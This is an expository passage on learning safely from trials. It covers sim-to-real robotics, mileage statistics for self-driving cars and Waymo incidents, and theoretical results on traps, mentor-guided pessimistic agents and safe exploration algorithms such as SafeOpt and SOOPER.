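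A hypothetical robot moves at 2 metres per second and has to stop before it reaches a wall. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot learns to brake 0.41 metres from the wall. The real floor has a coefficient of 0.4, so the robot needs 0.51 metres to stop and hits the wall. If the simulator instead varies friction between 0.3 and 0.8 and heavily penalises collisions, the robot learns to brake at 0.68 metres, which is enough for every floor in that range. This loses a little time on most floors, and the robot still hits the wall on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, where it would need 1.02 metres. The researchers therefore have to choose a range that includes the real conditions.

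They can also correct the simulator using real data. A few measured stops would show that the coefficient is about 0.4, and the robot could then brake later than the randomised one without hitting the wall. But the correction holds only for floors like the one where they measured the stops.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone, Swift, to race through a course of seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift learned to fly in simulation in less than an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers then flew it on the real course for about 50 seconds, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator for further training.

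Swift then raced three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from slower flying. The human pilots could often carry on after a crash, but Swift had not trained for that. Kaufmann and colleagues also warned that its vision could fail if the lighting changed. Its success on the course they had measured is weak evidence of how it would perform in other conditions.

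Newer work applies the same methods to robots with many more joints. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The simulation heavily randomised the robot's physics and included rough ground and random pushes. The policies then worked on real robots.

Faster movements still need real data. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation to copy athletic moves such as jumps and kicks, then recorded the real robot attempting them. A second network learned which corrections to the motor commands would make the simulated robot move as the real one had. More practice in the corrected simulator reduced the robot's error in following its target movements by up to about half. Collecting the recordings overheated motors and damaged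 two robots, and the moves the simulator reproduced least accurately were also the most likely to break the robot. To limit the data they needed, the researchers corrected only the ankles in the real-world version.

### Self-driving cars

With cars, the trials put other people at risk, and the worst outcome is too rare to measure quickly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, a company would need

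−ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and measuring a rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion. Injuries are far more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

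Strictly speaking, each major software update resets the count of miles driven, because a different program drove the earlier miles. This is one of the best reasons to simulate. A company can run a new version through every difficult situation its cars have recorded, which takes hours and endangers nobody. But if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the driver behind it in the recording won't react, so the company also needs a model of how people respond.

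Simulation can also test driving software in crashes it has never been in. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, Google's sister company, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and no crash occurred. In 39 it replaced the other driver, and it avoided 32 of the crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, its car was struck from behind. The 52 successes mostly show that the software obeys traffic rules. The other 39 simulations are more informative, but their results depend on how accurately the researchers reconstructed the last few seconds before each crash.

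Another method makes dangerous encounters more common and then corrects for the change, as importance sampling does. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shuo Feng and colleagues as an example of testing that doesn't rely on rare events occurring by chance. Feng's team trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and reported that tests ran between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. At the lower figure, 275 million miles would shrink to 275,000. The corrected result is accurate only if the model matches how often real drivers create such situations.

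Waymo has now driven far enough for its road record to be informative. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver. It reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large, and much of the crash data comes from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have had only about two deaths in the nearly 200 million miles Waymo had driven by February 2026.

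That month the company introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. It produces matching camera and laser-scanner data, and engineers can change the scene with a written description. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road. Its cars have hardly ever recorded such things, so the simulator has to rely on what Genie 3 learned from other video. Engineers can use it to see whether the software does something foolish when an elephant appears, but they can't reliably estimate how often the car would avoid the elephant, because nobody has checked how the simulated animal moves or reflects laser light.

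According to Wang and colleagues, a simulated test can be trusted only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests and the simulated situations cover the conditions in which the system will operate. The second condition is difficult to meet on public roads. In Austin, Texas, the school district counted at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, some after the company had updated its software to prevent this. These failures occurred even though school buses are common and Waymo had years of driving data and billions of simulated miles.

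A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different gap. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm the situation. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late, and some cars stopped in the road and added to the traffic jams. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would have missed this problem. To find it in advance, someone would have had to think of simulating a blackout with the whole fleet and the people answering its requests. Ma and colleagues warn that if a model leaves out a hazard altogether, adjusting the model's probabilities can't add it.

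## Learning safely from the trials that remain

Some facts are missing from all of an agent's records and from every simulator built on them. Somebody has to act in the world to learn these facts, and the agent has to get this done without causing the harm that simulation was meant to prevent.

### Two doors

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap in terms of *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent earns and what the best possible policy would have earned from the start. After an ordinary mistake, regret stops growing once the agent has learned better, but in a trap it keeps growing in proportion to time, however well the agent behaves afterwards.

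Suppose an agent opens one of two doors every morning. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. In one possible world, the right door gives a reward of 1 every day. In another, it leads to a cell with no exit, where the agent never receives any reward again. The two worlds look identical until somebody opens the right door.

An agent that never opens the right door is safe, but in the good world it earns half of what it could, forever. An agent that eventually opens it ends up in the cell in the bad world. Being only slightly curious doesn't help much, because an agent with a 1% chance of opening the door each day has a 97% chance of opening it within a year. So no learner that has to find out alone can guarantee both safety and eventual optimality, and more thinking time wouldn't change this.

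Kosoy's own example is harsher because either door may lead to the trap, so even the first choice is risky. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed on these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in a wide enough range of worlds.

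### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a much weaker ambition is dangerous. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in any world that a computer program could generate, its prospects eventually become as good as any agent's could be from the same position. This standard is so lenient that an agent in the cell meets it, because no agent could do better from there.

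The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for any event at all, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event to happen or lose the ability to cause it. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after *n* tries, although it keeps getting the opportunity.
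2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes that try isn't optimal in that world. So an agent that is optimal in every world has to keep trying everything, without end.
4. If each try has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through *N* tries is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which shrinks towards 0.

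The title refers to the agent's own destruction, but the event could equally be a bystander's death. An agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to cause a death, because an agent that can drive a car can also hit someone with it.

The theorem puts no limit on when the disaster happens, so it might come long after the agent's working life. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that rules out some possible worlds or settles for less than the best. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the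 agent is 99% sure that the reward will never come, and another try would lower the expected average to below 0.46. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring at that point.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can also leave exploration to someone it trusts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy that is safe but not very good. At each step, the agent does the following:

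1. Rank all its world models by probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of the total.
2. Score each policy by its expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for it, and pick the policy with the best score.
3. Draw one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better there than the score from step 2, by a margin that varies at random, let the mentor choose the action. Do the same if every policy's worst-case score is 0.

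Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. One of the agent's models matches the true world except that all rewards stop after the event. No observation can count against this model until the event happens, so it stays on the list in step 1. In this model, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The uncertainty penalties used in planning can fail when all the networks are confident and wrong, but here the list always includes a model that predicts disaster.

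This protection requires extreme caution. The chance that it fails is at most

(1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent gives the true world at the start, and *c* is the probability of the altered copy relative to that. If both are 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would raise *w*. Even so, the agent is an idealisation, because nobody can compute its probabilities except for very simple sets of models.

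The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't be the first to cure a disease either, unless the mentor took the decisive step. The agent can still get better at familiar tasks. If a mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to prefer the better action. Its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its requests become increasingly rare. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 warning from Chris Gaskett, who found that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

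### How often an agent has to ask

Kosoy's agent uses a simpler rule for asking for help. It assumes that its mentor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it lets the mentor act.

The number of delegations then grows only with the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many delegations, while the average regret per step falls to about a tenth. But the proof requires a fixed list of hypotheses and a finite number of states, and doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the upper bound on delegations.

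Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent must judge whether a new one is similar enough to those it knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an action a mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with added risk at most proportional to the difference between them. Their agent learns to imitate the mentor and asks for help when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

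They first prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the policy is simple enough to be learned in a setting where mistakes are harmless, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps that need help approach 0 as the horizon grows.

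Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world with traps. In their bounds on avoiding catastrophe, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how quickly the need for help grows with *n*.

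| Features | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These are worst-case limits, and a useful agent would probably ask far less often. But a hospital ward has many more than ten relevant features, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that an agent there could soon work alone.

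A mentor's behaviour can also be safe partly by luck. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to occur to them, and they may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. It is therefore safer for the mentor to choose the action than to watch the agent and object.

### Expanding a region that is already safe

When nobody can demonstrate the answer, an agent can start with something safe and move outwards in small steps. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where doctors want the most helpful setting but must not try a painful one.

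SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is safe from the start. It also assumes that the result is smooth, changing by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two settings. It counts a new setting *x*′ as safe if there is a safe setting *x* for which

lower limit at *x* − *L* × distance from *x* to *x*′ ≥ safety threshold.

The lower limit is the worst statistically plausible result at *x*. SafeOpt then tries the safe setting with the most uncertain result, among those that might be the best or might help to enlarge the region.

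Suppose a patient's comfort score must stay above 0 and can change by at most 2 per unit of current. If a current of 10 scores at least 5, every current up to 12.5 is safe. If a trial at 12.5 then scores at least 3, the safe range extends to 14. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the threshold. With high probability, SafeOpt never crosses the threshold and finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach this way. It can't reach a better setting on the far side of a painful range.

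All this depends on *L*, which *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes as critical to safety but usually unknown. If comfort could really fall by 10 per unit, the trial at 12.5 might score −20. A designer who cautiously sets *L* to 50 allows a first step of only 0.1. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular versions of SafeOpt don't use the smoothness limit to decide what is safe, so they depend on their statistical model.

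### Trials that can be undone, and small ones

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but an agent that moves through the world must also be able to get back from wherever it goes. Sui and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel that allows only policies under which the agent can very probably recover from any state it visits. Sometimes no such policy exists. A judgment that an act can be undone is also a prediction, and it may be wrong. A firm that has never restored a database from its backup doesn't know that it can, so restoring a copy is a sensible trial to run before any risky change.

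Small trials limit the damage if something goes wrong, but some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose any two copies of an agent working in the same system have a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of ruining each other's work. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so a trial with ten would run for about six years on average before the first conflict. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs and would have about five conflicts a day. Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco because of a similar problem, with delays caused by many cars requesting help at once. Increasing the scale in stages helps, as long as the agent waits long enough at each stage and can still go back.

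### Letting the simulator choose the trial

When a simulator's predictions are too uncertain to settle a decision, the simulator can still show which trial would settle it. Suppose an agent controls the gate of a reservoir. Opening the gate fully before a storm gains 100 if the channel downstream is clear, but floods a farm and loses 1,000 if the channel is blocked. Nobody can reach the channel to inspect it. Two versions of the agent's simulator fit the records, one with a clear channel (80% probable) and one with a blocked channel (20%). Opening the gate fully has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so without more evidence the agent keeps it shut and gets 0.

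The agent now simulates three one-hour trials in both versions. A blocked channel would cause damage worth 5 in the 10% trial and 200 in the 50% trial.

| Gate opening | Predicted rise in water, clear or blocked | Chance of misreading the result | Expected harm from the trial | Expected total with the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 cm or 1.1 cm | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 cm or 16 cm | 5% | 1 | 65 |
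| 50% | 50 cm or 110 cm | Almost none | 40 | 40 |

The middle trial is best. If the agent opens the gate fully whenever the channel looks clear, it expects 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 66, minus 1 for the harm from the trial, which leaves 65. The largest trial gives a more reliable answer but does too much of the damage it is meant to prevent. The value of a computation is calculated the same way, except that here the possible harm from the trial is also subtracted.

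The agent then uses the result to correct the simulator. If the water rises by about 10 cm, the probability that the channel is blocked falls from 20% to 1.3%, and the agent can adjust the shape of the simulated channel to match the reading. Repeating the trial before opening the gate fully would raise the expected total to about 71, if the errors in the two readings are independent.

If the water rises by 30 cm, neither version is right, and the agent should close the gate and look for another explanation. This possibility is a reason to begin with the 1% opening, even though the table gives that opening a value of zero. The estimates of harm come from the same two versions, and an unexpected result at 1% would show that both are wrong while there was still little water in the channel.

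### Counting violations during learning

Recent algorithms combine trial and simulation in a similar way on larger problems. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) has the agent plan optimistically about the parts of the world it doesn't know, which draws it towards informative trials, but pessimistically about whether it will stay within its safety limits.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback, a cautious policy that came from old records or a simulator. Before each action by a new policy, the method, SOOPER, adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the cautious policy took over after that action. The new policy may act if the total stays within a budget. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 25 and the agent has used 12, the new policy may take an action with an estimate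 of 10, but an estimate of 15 would make the cautious policy take over.

The new policy practises in a learned world model. Each simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the agent is credited only with a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from then on. The new policy therefore learns better routes that don't trigger the cautious policy. Data from the real runs make the model more certain, which lowers the estimates of harm and lets the agent go further.

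Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode if the cautious policy is safe and the model's uncertainty is realistic. On two standard sets of simulated tasks, SOOPER was substantially safer than other leading methods for safe exploration and also earned more reward. They also tested it on real hardware.

An agent without a safe policy to start from has a harder problem. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that such an agent needs experience of potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate world model, but would have to know all the hazards beforehand to avoid every violation. Their method, SPOWL, learns a safe policy and a world model together. It carries out a plan from the model only if it expects the plan's first action to bring at least as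 much reward as the policy's choice and no more harm. They measured the average harm per step over the whole of training and report that SPOWL came close to zero violations on a range of simulated tasks and outperformed existing methods.

Latyshev and colleagues also note that methods without a world model often need many real interactions to learn safe behaviour, so they can commit more violations while learning. At one violation per 1,000 steps, an agent that learns in 10 million steps commits 10,000 violations, while one that learns in 1 million commits 1,000. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, where a violation hurts nobody.

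### When caution does harm

A car can avoid hitting anyone by waiting at every unclear junction, but Ma and colleagues warn that repeated waiting can cause deadlock or make other drivers less predictable. At a left turn with a blocked view, they suggest that the car creep forward to see more, which is itself a small trial. Standing still can also be unsafe. A humanoid robot carrying a heavy load on slippery ground may have to shift its balance before it can wait.

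Yudkowsky's argument that an AI can put off a dangerous action for weeks works only if the delay harms nobody. Suppose a new hospital alarm would prevent two injuries a month, unless it has a hidden fault that would injure 50 people. Another month of testing would reveal the fault. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the extra month prevents five injuries on average and allows 1.8 that the alarm would have prevented. If the chance is 1%, the extra month prevents 0.5 and allows about two, so testing does more harm than good. The break-even point is a chance of just under 4%.

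Pessimism settles such cases only if the agent's goals include the harm it fails to prevent. Suppose opening a fire door might let smoke reach one person, while leaving it shut might trap twenty. An agent that counts only the injuries it causes will leave the door shut. An agent that counts all of them will compare the worst plausible outcomes of acting and not acting, and will open the door even if it is very pessimistic.
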